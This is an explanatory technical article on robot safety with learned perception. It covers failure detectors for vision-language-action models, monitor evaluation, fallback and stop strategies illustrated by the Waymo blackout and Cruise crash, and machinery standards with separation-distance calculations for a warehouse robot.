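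Researchers use the same idea to decide when a VLA's failure score should raise an alarm. SAFE, a widely used detector, computes this score at every step from the VLA's internal activity. It calibrates the alarm threshold on successful runs, so that only a chosen share of them would trigger a false alarm. This guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, so even a detector that produced random scores could meet it.

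Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested the failure detector SAFE when its calibration runs didn't resemble the robot's real work. A real arm controlled by π0 faced new objects, clutter, different lighting and new tasks. SAFE's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, averaged 0.41 across nine threshold settings. Labelling every run a failure would have scored 0.73. That baseline is high because more than half the runs failed, and SAFE's average includes some settings that rarely raise an alarm. Even so, SAFE's alarms would have been a poor basis for trusting this robot.

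Adding runs with distracting objects or reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data raised the score to 0.54. Adding them to the calibration data alone raised it only to 0.45, so a better threshold could not make up for a detector that had learned the wrong signs of failure. With another VLA, π0-FAST, the full method scored 0.81, above both SAFE (0.75) and the always-failure baseline (0.77).

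*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a different approach, which limits both false alarms and missed failures. It searches for a threshold that meets both limits with 90% confidence, and does not certify the detector if it finds none. The paper compares this approach with existing conformal methods in 14 simulated experiments, which split the tasks into familiar and unfamiliar ones in different ways.

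One conformal method met its false-alarm target on familiar tasks in only 57% to 71% of the experiments, because a method that is right on average can still exceed its target in many individual cases. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the target in at most 21% of experiments. The new method met both limits on familiar tasks in every experiment where it certified the detector. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false-alarm limit in 40% to 86% of the experiments where it certified the detector, depending on the target. It did not certify the detector in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments, which is useful to know before the robot starts work. Podolinsky and colleagues describe these figures as trends, since 14 experiments are too few for precise rates.

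### 1,800 misses an hour

A 95% guarantee is weak by the standards of machine safety. If the warehouse robot makes ten decisions a second and 5% of them rest on a distance that is wrong by more than the margin, it makes 0.05 × 10 × 3,600 = 1,800 such errors an hour. Safety standards for machinery often require a safety function to have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours so, taken literally, the robot's error rate is almost two billion times too high.

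The comparison is inexact, partly because an error usually matters only when an obstacle is close enough to limit the robot's speed. If that happens in 1 decision in 1,000, about 1.8 of the 1,800 errors remain. Some of these will exceed the margin by only a centimetre, which the 0.2 m of spare stopping distance can absorb. A laser scanner may also stop the robot when the camera is wrong. The required failure rates mostly describe random hardware faults, whereas a learned detector may repeat a mistake every time it processes the same scene.

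Whether errors come singly or in runs can matter more than any of this. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, consider a car that takes ten images a second and approaches a stopped vehicle. They put the chance of missing the vehicle in one image at up to 23%. The car's tracking software remembers an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five further misses lead to a crash. The chance of 14 misses in a row would be about one in a billion if the misses were independent, but almost one in four if whatever hid the vehicle in one image hid it in all of them.

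For their safety case, Salvi and colleagues cautiously assume that every missed stopped vehicle leads to a crash. With a stopped vehicle every 500 m and a speed of 40 km/h, this gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per image, or about 18 an hour. No real car would crash that often, but justifying a much lower figure requires measuring how misses cluster.

Testing alone can hardly show that a robot's dangerous failures are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, a company would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night would take more than three years to reach that total, and a change to the detector could force the company to restart the test.

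### How to judge a monitor

A monitor can do well on one measure and be useless on another, so engineers need to know which hazards it misses, how often it raises false alarms, how much warning it gives, and whether it makes the robot as a whole safer. Salvi and colleagues compared several monitors for a camera-based vehicle detector. Their own monitor groups images by conditions such as weather, brightness and contrast, and learns readable rules about when the detector is unreliable. The table shows how the monitors handled stopped vehicles that the detector missed, as percentages of all test images.

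| Monitor | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Readable rules | 0.00% | 0.50% | 3% |

The neural network caught about 85% of the hazards but intervened needlessly in 77% of the images, so it did little better than a monitor that raises the alarm nearly all the time. The readable rules caught none of the hazards, though Salvi and colleagues count it in the rules' favour that they rarely interrupted the car. Only about a dozen images contained a hazard, which is too few to show which monitor is better. Hazards caught and missed should add up to the same total in every row, but the totals vary from 0.38% to 0.57%, so the monitors may not have been tested on the same images.

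False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones. If half of all runs fail, 90% of its alarms are correct. If 1 run in 100 fails, only about 1 alarm in 12 is correct, and staff may start to ignore them. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58% to 71% of their detector's alarms were correct, depending on the target. On a more reliable robot, a smaller share of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

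A correct alarm can still come too late. The warehouse robot needs 1.0 s to stop from 1.2 m/s. If the alarm comes 0.4 s before the robot would reach an obstacle, the robot will still hit it at about 0.9 m/s. Many studies of VLAs don't check whether alarms come early enough, because they count any alarm during a failed run as correct.

Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm only if it is raised by the time the failure begins, which an AI model judged from the videos. Their score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random from the start would score 20%. On a real robot, their detector scored 47.6% on familiar tasks but only 25.8% on unfamiliar ones. In simulation, with a whole type of skill missing from the training data, it scored 39.0%, compared with 30.1% for a version of SAFE. Current detectors therefore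 catch fewer than half of failures in time when the robot does something new.

A monitor's effect on the whole system is the hardest to measure, because many perception errors have no consequences. Ferreira and colleagues describe tests that run the same simulated drive with and without the monitor and count the accidents it prevents and its needless interventions. Such tests can also reveal dangers that tests on recorded images miss, because the robot's reaction to one error affects what it sees next.

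### When one cause blinds the detector and its monitor

Suppose someone opens a cold store and fog drifts into the aisle, so thick that neither the camera nor the lidar can detect a trolley there. The cross-check on the model car would compare two empty lists and report agreement. A plausibility check would find nothing wrong with an aisle that stays empty. The repeated runs of Monte Carlo dropout might also agree that nothing is there, so all three monitors could miss the error.

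A check on image contrast could still raise an alarm, even though it uses the same camera, because the fog that hides the trolley also lowers the contrast. Sharing a sensor with the perception system is therefore less of a problem for a monitor than missing the same failures. Engineers choosing a monitor should ask what it would register for each likely cause of failure.

A site can also test whether the robot can see, for example by fixing markers to its racks at known positions. If the map shows a marker 5 m ahead and the camera can't find it, the robot should not treat the aisle as clear to that distance. The markers must be at least as hard to detect as the obstacles, because a bright reflector may remain visible in fog that hides a dark trolley.

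Combining different kinds of evidence can work well. Ferreira and colleagues describe an aircraft taxiing system with four monitors, which drew on several sensors, conventional image processing and an input reconstruction check. In its tests, the monitors prevented every runway departure the neural network would otherwise have caused.

Engineers have to test the detector and its monitors together in fog, glare and dirt to find out whether the monitors still catch the detector's misses when the same condition affects both. Multiplying their separate error rates would give far too low a figure for how often they fail together, as it would for the glass that a camera and a laser scanner both miss. If most of the remaining misses come from fog, stopping the robot whenever there is fog would remove most of the risk, while improving the monitor in clear air would hardly help.

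## What a robot does when its permission or its sensing runs out

The warehouse robot can still be dangerous after a refusal or an expired lease, because it may be travelling at 1.2 m/s with cartons on its platform. It needs a fallback action, which can also injure someone. Stopping is the obvious fallback, but a robot that stops for every doubtful image gets little work done, and some machines become more dangerous when they stop.

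Engineers can list the alternatives in order, and the robot goes through them until it reaches one that its remaining evidence and permission support.

| Fallback | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | Time, and a view that could settle the doubt | The new view adds nothing |
| Slow down | Sensing that still covers the shorter stopping distance | The robot can't tell how far it can see |
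| Choose a less demanding action | An alternative that engineers have tested | No alternative suits every plausible state |
| Ask a person | A working link, someone free to answer and a safe place to wait | The answer comes late or relies on the same bad image |
| Stop | Working brakes and a stable posture | The robot falls, drops its load or blocks the way |
| Move to a safer place | Knowledge of everything around and under the robot | The robot hits or drags something it has not detected |

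The fallbacks are ordered roughly by how much they disrupt the job, not by how much sensing they need. Moving to a safer place requires more sensing than stopping does, so a robot that has lost most of its sensing may have to stay where it stops.

The robotaxi company Cruise used a ladder of this kind. Its *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) includes an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which lists five "degraded states". A car with a harmless fault could finish its shift. A car with a tolerable fault in a safety system completed its trip under stricter limits and returned for repair. More serious faults made the car pull over, or slow gradually under its backup system while avoiding places such as intersections. If the car lost its main driving system completely, it stopped quickly in its lane.

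Cruise ranked these states by how well the car could still drive. The ranking works for broken parts, but it would not reveal when a car with no broken parts misjudges what is around it.

### Looking again

*When to Make a Decision*, the October 2026 proposal about collecting mugs, gives its robot four choices: find a better viewpoint, inspect or handle an object, ask the user, or carry out the task. The choice depends on why the robot is unsure. If the detector's confidence is low, a closer look may help. If several objects match the instruction, the robot may have to ask which one the user meant. To find empty boxes, it could lift each one and judge by the weight. The proposal is still conceptual, and tests are planned in simulation and on a humanoid torso with a mobile base.

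There is some evidence that models look repeatedly when they can. *Robo-Harness K1* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a vision-language model tools for outlining objects, measuring distances and suggesting grasps, and let it decide when to use them. In 180 simulated runs, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 1,604 perception requests, and 1,036 of them (64.6%) came after the first image, while the robot was working.

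On 60 matched tasks, K1 raised Gemini's success rate from 16.7% to 71.7% and GPT-6 Astra's from 63.3% to 93.3%. Repeated looking explains only part of the gain, because K1 also used depth data while the comparison systems had only colour images. Fresh measurements also appear to matter, since success on 30 tasks fell from 70% to 40% when the researchers removed the function that updates measured points as the robot moves.

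These looks are slow. With K1, Astra took 7.31 minutes per run instead of 4.47, or nearly 10 s per call. The simulator paused during each model call, so nothing in the scene could change. In a real aisle, a planner this slow should look again only when the robot is standing still or a faster layer is protecting it.

Looking again can also fail to help. In one failed attempt to place a plate, two late corrections moved the arm only 26% and 10% of the requested distance. The plate was still 6.7 cm out of line near the end. Although the model had measured the error, it kept ordering small corrections until its budget ran out. A ladder therefore needs a rule for giving up, such as moving on after two looks that don't change what the robot may do.

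Sometimes the robot can't get a better view. In *Active Visual Perception*, a review of systems that choose their own views, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn that a promising viewpoint may be unreachable, unsafe or take too much effort to reach. If the warehouse robot has to edge past a stack of cartons to see behind them, that movement needs authorisation like any other.

### Slowing down and attempting less

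If the warehouse robot can rely on its sensors for only 0.5 m, it can travel at up to about 0.66 m/s among stationary objects. At 0.3 m the limit is 0.29 m/s, and at 0.2 m it is zero, because the margin uses up the whole distance. The harness needs the reliable sensing distance to set the speed. A fogged camera may not provide it, but a second sensor or a marker at a known position can.

A less demanding action gives up part of the goal. If the robot can't read a carton's barcode, it can leave that carton and fetch the next one. If it can't judge whether a carton will fit on a shelf, it can keep the carton on its platform. Engineers need to test such alternatives in advance. Otherwise the supposedly safer action is just another proposal from the planner and has to pass the same checks as the original action.

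### Asking a person

A robot that asks for help needs a rule for when to ask, and a planner's raw confidence is a poor basis for one. Conformal prediction, which can turn past errors into a safety margin, can also calibrate requests for help. Suppose a worker says "fetch the blue pallet", and the planner gives each possible pallet a score between 0 and 1:

1. For 199 earlier instructions, engineers record the score that the planner gave to the action the worker really wanted.
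2. They sort these scores from highest to lowest and take the 190th, which might be 0.30.
3. For each new instruction, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.30.
4. If exactly one action remains, the robot proposes it. Otherwise it asks.

If the pallet in bay 4 scores 0.55 and the one in bay 5 scores 0.38, the robot asks which one the worker meant. If bay 4 scores 0.90 and no other pallet reaches 0.30, it proposes bay 4. If new instructions resemble the old ones, the robot will keep the action the worker wanted among its options at least 95% of the time. If workers also answer its questions correctly, it will misunderstand at most 5% of instructions.

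This limits mistakes but not the number of questions, so a poor planner could meet the same target by asking almost every time. The guarantee covers only what the worker wanted, so the harness must still refuse the drive if the route to bay 5 is blocked. Sometimes the robot can avoid interrupting anyone by first checking the pallets' colours from another angle.

The person who answers also needs evidence the robot doesn't have. Someone who sees only the same fogged image can't add much by approving the drive. The robot needs a safe place to wait until the answer arrives, and engineers must decide in advance what it does if nobody replies.

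A site also needs enough people to answer requests for help. Suppose it has 100 robots, each asking for help twice an hour while working, and each answer takes one minute. That is 200 minutes of work an hour, which four people can handle. Then humidity fogs lenses throughout the building, and each working robot asks six times an hour. The four people can still answer only 240 requests an hour, enough to keep 40 robots working. Once the queue settles, the other 60 robots are standing still at any given time, and each request waits about 15 minutes for an answer.

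### Waymo's cars in a power cut

A similar surge affected Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to congestion.

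Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed timeline. Some lights were already out at noon, but the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo's own account therefore supports the claim that requests arrived faster than people could answer them. The company gave no figures for the number of requests, the waiting times or the staff on duty, so its account doesn't show how large the gap was. At a city hearing the following March, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

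In the most detailed count available, between noon and 11 pm, Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The total includes stops away from dark lights, and Waymo notes that an expert would have to review each stop to establish whether help was really necessary. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area, so its figure must count stops rather than cars.

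SFCTA reports that at least three of the stopped cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car's caution was reasonable by itself, but the same cause made many cars request remote assistance at once. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis blocked others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

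Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer of them. This deals with the shared cause once instead of car by car. A warehouse could similarly lower every robot's speed limit when several lenses fog up. But fewer requests also mean fewer human checks. To judge how much the change reduces safety, the public would need to know how often remote workers told a car not to cross, which Waymo's accounts do not include.

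### Three ways to stop

When a robot has to stop, engineers must decide what happens to its power. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. *Stop Categories*, by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, summarises them, and the company's *Glossary* describes how the arm moves. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

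| Category | Power to the motors | Movement | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Each joint brakes as fast as possible, so the arm may leave its path | A fault in the safety controls |
| 1 | Cut once the robot has stopped | A controlled stop along the planned path | A mobile robot with a load |
| 2 | Kept on | A controlled stop, after which the motors keep their power | An arm holding a heavy carton |

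A category 0 stop depends on the least software, which makes it useful when the control system itself has failed. But it works well only if the machine has brakes that close without power. If the warehouse robot had no such brakes and friction alone slowed it at 0.3 m/s², it would roll 2.4 m from 1.2 m/s, compared with its normal braking distance of 0.45 m.

When an arm stops, the main hazard can be a dropped load. A gripper that needs power to squeeze will drop its load immediately in a category 0 stop, and in a category 1 stop as soon as the power goes off. A category 2 stop keeps the power on and the load gripped, but a fault could then start the arm moving again, so a separate check must confirm that it stays still. A gripper that closes by spring force avoids this problem because it holds the load without power.

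Cutting power to a walking humanoid can cause a fall more dangerous than the original hazard, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out. Wheeled robots with a wide base stay upright without power, but a humanoid needs power to keep its balance. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the trade association A3, draws the same distinction in ZDNet Korea. ISO is drafting a safety standard for robots that have to keep balancing to stay upright. A humanoid might use a category 1 stop in which it kneels or sits before its power goes off. If the fault affects its balance, it may be unable to kneel or sit safely, so people need to keep out of the area where it could fall.

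The choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do, according to Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls. The categories don't specify where the machine stops. A driverless car can brake correctly and still block an ambulance, so designers often add a manoeuvre to move the car out of the way.

### When the fallback makes things worse

In automated driving, the stable stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre is called a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, cautions that the name does not guarantee minimal risk, as the crash he analyses shows.

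On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

According to Exponent's analysis in the Cruise filing, the car's lidar could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg just before the impact. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision called for the car to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and the car moved off.

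Remote staff could not prevent this. They connected within 5 s of the impact, but the car had started moving again after 1.83 s. It came to rest at 8.8 s, after differences in wheel rotation triggered a degraded state. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 m. The wheel sensors limited the harm even though the software had not identified the problem. This is a good reason to monitor a fallback with more than one kind of evidence.

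The car was not in a degraded state before the crash, and Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to it. When choosing how to respond to a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so it did not need to recognise her as a pedestrian, but it lacked her position. After such an impact, a person could plausibly be under the car. In that state, pulling over fails the worst-case test because it would drag her, while standing still would not.

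Koopman concludes from this that a vehicle should not move after a crash until it knows unambiguously where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also argues that a short wait for remote assistance is justified after a collision, regardless of public pressure to keep traffic moving. He suggests that earlier criticism of stalled robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars clear the road quickly.

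Waymo's experience shows that waiting can also be dangerous, so cars should follow different rules after a collision and at dark traffic lights. Collisions are rare, and moving afterwards could kill someone, so the car should wait for a person. Dark traffic lights can require thousands of decisions in one evening, too many for a staff of ordinary size to check quickly. If a car there gets no answer within a set time, it could look for a place to park, provided it has touched nothing and its sensors show a clear route.

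### One trip with a fogged lens

The warehouse robot has just left a cold store and is driving down a warm aisle at 1.2 m/s. Its arm is folded and empty, and there are cartons on its platform. Its laser scanner shows 3.0 m of clear aisle with nothing moving. The harness, which runs on a computer elsewhere in the building, renews the 1.7 s lease every 0.5 s.

Moisture from the warm air then settles on the cold camera lens. The table follows the robot from the start of this drive.

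| Time | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Normal driving | 1.2 m/s, with a 1.7 s lease |
| 4.0 s | Image contrast falls below its limit | The harness takes another image |
| 4.1 s | The second image is no better | The harness lowers the speed limit to 0.5 m/s |
| 4.8 s | The robot reaches 0.5 m/s | The harness sends it to a waiting bay and asks a worker to wipe the lens |
| 12.0 s | The robot passes behind steel racking | The renewal based on this scan is the last to arrive |
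| 12.8 s | The lease expires | The executor starts a category 1 stop |
| 13.4 s | The robot is standing still | The executor cuts motor power and the parking brake holds |

Looking again takes a tenth of a second, so it is worth trying, but it fails because the second image comes through the same wet lens. Slowing down works because the robot can still detect obstacles with its scanner, which has a heated window, passes its self-test and still finds the rack markers at their expected distances. The robot can't tell a person from a pallet, so it has to keep to the speed limit for moving near people.

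Driving to the waiting bay is a less demanding goal than collecting another carton, which would be pointless because the robot can't read barcodes through the fog. The robot asks the worker about the lens, which someone on the spot can inspect directly, rather than asking for approval to drive based on a blurred picture.

At 0.5 m/s, with a person possibly approaching, the lease lasts 0.81 s from the scan. The harness now sends a renewal every 0.2 s, so the lease outlasts two lost messages in a row but not three. Behind the racking, the robot loses three in a row and the lease expires. It travels 0.61 m between the last successful scan and standing still. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would cover 2.19 m in that time. Together they cover 2.80 m of the 3.0 m, leaving the intended margin of 0.2 m.

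The robot is now blocking the aisle a few metres short of the bay. The executor could be designed to finish the drive with the scanner alone, but this would extend a permission that nobody has renewed, and the scanner's beam might pass over a worker crouching beside a rack. The site therefore leaves the robot there and sends the other robots by another route. A site with only one aisle to its fire exit might reasonably let the robot finish the drive, but it would then need sensors that cover the floor.

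### Conditions for restarting

When the link recovers at 17 s, the three missing renewals arrive together, and the executor rejects them as too old. Kollmorgen, a manufacturer of motor drives, lists a related requirement for stop functions: resetting one must not create a hazardous situation. Clearing a stop should therefore make a new start possible without itself turning the wheels. For the warehouse robot, the site could require all of these before it moves:

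1. The cause of the stop has gone, or the robot is operating under limits that allow for it.
2. The robot has touched nothing since its last check. If it may have, a person has looked around and underneath it.
3. A new scan shows that the path is clear, and another sensor or a worker has checked any nearby space that the scanner doesn't cover.
4. The harness knows where the load is and whether the arm is holding anything.
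5. The executor has admitted the trip again and started a new lease.

The second condition applies Koopman's lesson to a warehouse. A gentle bump on a wheel could be packaging or someone's foot, and the robot should not keep driving when it can't tell which.

Requiring a person to approve every restart would make each restart safer but could overwhelm the staff. If each restart took one minute, the 72 stops an hour calculated earlier for renewals every 0.5 s would occupy more than one full-time worker per robot. People under that pressure would probably start approving restarts without looking. The site can avoid this by letting the robot restart automatically after a brief loss of the link if it meets all five conditions, and by reserving human checks for possible contact and unexplained stops.

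In this case the link is back, nothing has touched the robot, and low-mounted distance sensors show that the floor beside it is clear. The harness grants a new lease with a 0.5 m/s limit, because the lens is still wet, and the robot drives to the bay, where a worker wipes the lens. The harness allows 1.2 m/s again only after the contrast has stayed normal for ten seconds, because a lens that is still cold can fog up again.

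## What safety standards and machinery law require

The warehouse in the last example chose its own conditions for restarting a robot, but a company that sells robots must meet binding requirements set by machinery law. Technical standards describe accepted ways to meet those requirements. Standards are voluntary, though the European Union officially recognises some as "harmonised". Its authorities presume that a machine built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements which that standard covers.

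The committees that wrote most of these documents did not have execution leases or perception sufficiency tests in mind. Connecting the requirements to the three limits therefore takes interpretation, and an assessor might connect them differently.

### Safety functions and failure rates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Stopping for a person in the aisle is therefore a safety function, but choosing the quickest route is not, because taking a slower one doesn't put anyone at greater risk. Engineers call a function "safety-rated" when they have shown that the whole chain, from the sensor to the brakes, is reliable enough for the risk.

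ISO 13849-1, the main standard for control systems that perform safety functions, defines five performance levels. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to work when someone needs it.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
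| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

Engineers determine the level a function needs by considering how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could avoid it. A loaded warehouse robot could cause a lasting injury, and people use its aisle all day, but an alert worker can usually step aside, so the function needs level d. If the aisle left no room to step aside, the function would need level e.

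Failure rates add up along the chain. Suppose a laser scanner fails dangerously at a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a safety controller at 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the brakes at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The total, 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, is within level d. If the scanner's signal also had to pass through an ordinary computer that fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the function would not reach even level a.

ISO 13849-1 requires more than a low failure rate. It also covers how the system detects its own faults, how engineers develop its software, and whether a single fault can disable it. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, generally required performance level d and a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function.

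If a site relies on a lease's expiry to protect people, the expiry becomes a safety function, and a timer in the executor would be hard to justify without a backup in the motor electronics. But if a safety-rated scanner protects people whatever the harness does, the lease can be ordinary software, and its job is to end work that nobody wants any more.

An envelope can be divided similarly. The barcode check in the warehouse envelope protects cartons, so it needs no performance level. The load sensor is harder to classify because a heavier load lengthens the braking distance. If the robot uses the measured load to set its speed, the sensor is part of the safety chain. The site can avoid this by calculating every stopping distance for the heaviest load that could fit on the platform, but trips will be slower.

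### Bounds on tasks and movement

The Machinery Regulation comes close to requiring an operating envelope. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and works with some autonomy, its control system must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This limits what the machine does as well as where it goes. If the warehouse robot pushed a stuck pallet with its body, it might be acting outside its defined task even if it stayed in its permitted aisle. The regulation does not specify how detailed the task definition must be, so a vague one such as "moves goods" would leave little for a check to enforce.

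Manufacturers must also work out the limits of the machine, including misuse they can reasonably foresee. For example, staff in a hurry will sometimes put 120 kg on a platform with an 80 kg limit, so a label stating the limit may not be enough. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even while the machine is learning, if the change could create a hazard. For an operating envelope, this means a planner may propose a new route but must not be able to raise its own speed limit.

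The regulation requires the machine to be able to log interventions and the versions of its safety software, with each log available for five years after the upload. Software-based safety systems on self-evolving machines must also record data about their safety decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year. After an accident, an investigator could use these records to find out which envelope was in force and why the robot authorised a movement.

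ISO revised its standard for industrial robots in 2025. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the two editions and found that the first part, which covers the robot itself, now defines 81 terms, up from 38. The new terms include "software limit", "monitored standstill" and "separation distance", which give engineers a shared vocabulary for writing an envelope. This part excludes applications on mobile platforms, service robots that deal with the public, and consumer products, so it covers an arm on a fixed base in a factory but not the warehouse robot's driving.

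ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, is a better fit for the wheeled base. It divides a site into zones according to who may enter and how much room they have to stand clear of a passing truck. Where there is too little room, the truck needs stricter measures, such as a lower speed. An envelope based on this standard would give each zone its own limits. The zone map would also need regular checks, because pallets left along the side of an aisle can narrow it.

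### How much distance to keep from a person

With "speed and separation monitoring", a robot can work near people without a fence. It measures the distance to the nearest person and slows down or stops before that distance becomes too short. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the part of the robot standard that covers complete installations, includes the method in a normative annex, which anyone claiming to follow the standard must apply.

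The required distance is the sum of six terms:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_rT_r + B + C + Z_s + Z_r

The person walks at speed v_h throughout the robot's reaction time T_r and stopping time T_s. The robot travels at speed v_r until it reacts, then covers its braking distance B. C is the intrusion allowance, the distance part of a body can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it. Z_s and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

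The table applies the formula to an illustrative factory robot moving at 1.0 m/s and to the warehouse robot at 1.2 m/s. In both cases a person approaches at 1.6 m/s. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the warehouse robot, but the same reasoning applies to it.

| Term | Factory robot | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 1.0 = 1.60 m |
| Robot travel during reaction | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.30 m |
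| Robot stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.45 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Sensing error | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot position error | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| Required distance | 1.21 m | 2.67 m |

Human travel is the largest term in both columns, so the total depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses the same six terms for a small arm moving at up to 0.3 m/s, but assumes that people in its confined workspace move at no more than 0.8 m/s. Its figures add up to about 0.33 m, excluding the arm's stopping distance, and would add up to 0.51 m at a walking speed of 1.6 m/s.

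The intrusion allowance depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, a row of beams that stops a machine when something breaks one of them, ISO 13855 sets the allowance at 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects as small as 39 mm would need 200 mm, the value in the table.

A longer reaction time increases the required distance because the person and the robot both keep moving during it. For the factory robot, a further 0.2 s would add 0.2 × (1.6 + 1.0) = 0.52 m and bring the required distance to 1.73 m. If only a lease's expiry would stop the robot, the whole term of the lease would count as reaction time, so a 0.5 s lease would add 1.3 m.

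The values can also change after installation. In an example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a robot reacts 60 ms more slowly than before, its braking weakens to 1.2 m/s², and its sensing needs 0.10 m more allowance. The required distance rises from about 1.90 m to 2.86 m, with the weaker braking causing 0.70 m of the increase. A robot 2.0 m from a person was far enough away before these changes but is now 0.86 m too close.

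The paper recommends comparing such measurements with ranges that engineers have validated rather than treating the latest reading as exact. The warehouse envelope should therefore also include a maximum reaction time and a minimum braking rate. The robot could check its brakes at every routine stop, and the site could take it out of service when they weaken.

### From a distance to a speed limit

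The formula also works in reverse. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses it to find the highest speed at which a robot may approach a person who is a given distance away. If a is the robot's braking rate and Z the total of the three allowances, the limit at distance S is:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − Z)) − aT_r − v_h

For the warehouse robot, this gives the following limits, rounded down:

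| Distance to the person | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 1.36 m/s |
| 2.67 m | 1.20 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 0.84 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.54 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.21 m/s |
| 0.72 m | 0 |

The illustrative warehouse envelope allowed 1.5 m/s, or 0.5 m/s with a person within 2 m, which does not meet these limits. When a person is approaching, the robot needs 3.30 m of separation at 1.5 m/s and 1.42 m at 0.5 m/s. The envelope would therefore let it drive much too fast when the person is 2.1 m away, and slightly too fast at 1.0 m. Lowering the speed limit steadily as the person gets closer would remove both problems.

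Such a limit can be simple. In the robot cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a wider warning field around it. The robot works at full speed while the warning field is clear, slows in proportion to distance when someone enters it, and stops when they reach the protective field. If the warehouse robot's speed rose linearly from zero at 0.72 m to 1.2 m/s at 2.67 m, it would always be slightly below the formula's limit, because the formula's curve lies above that straight line.

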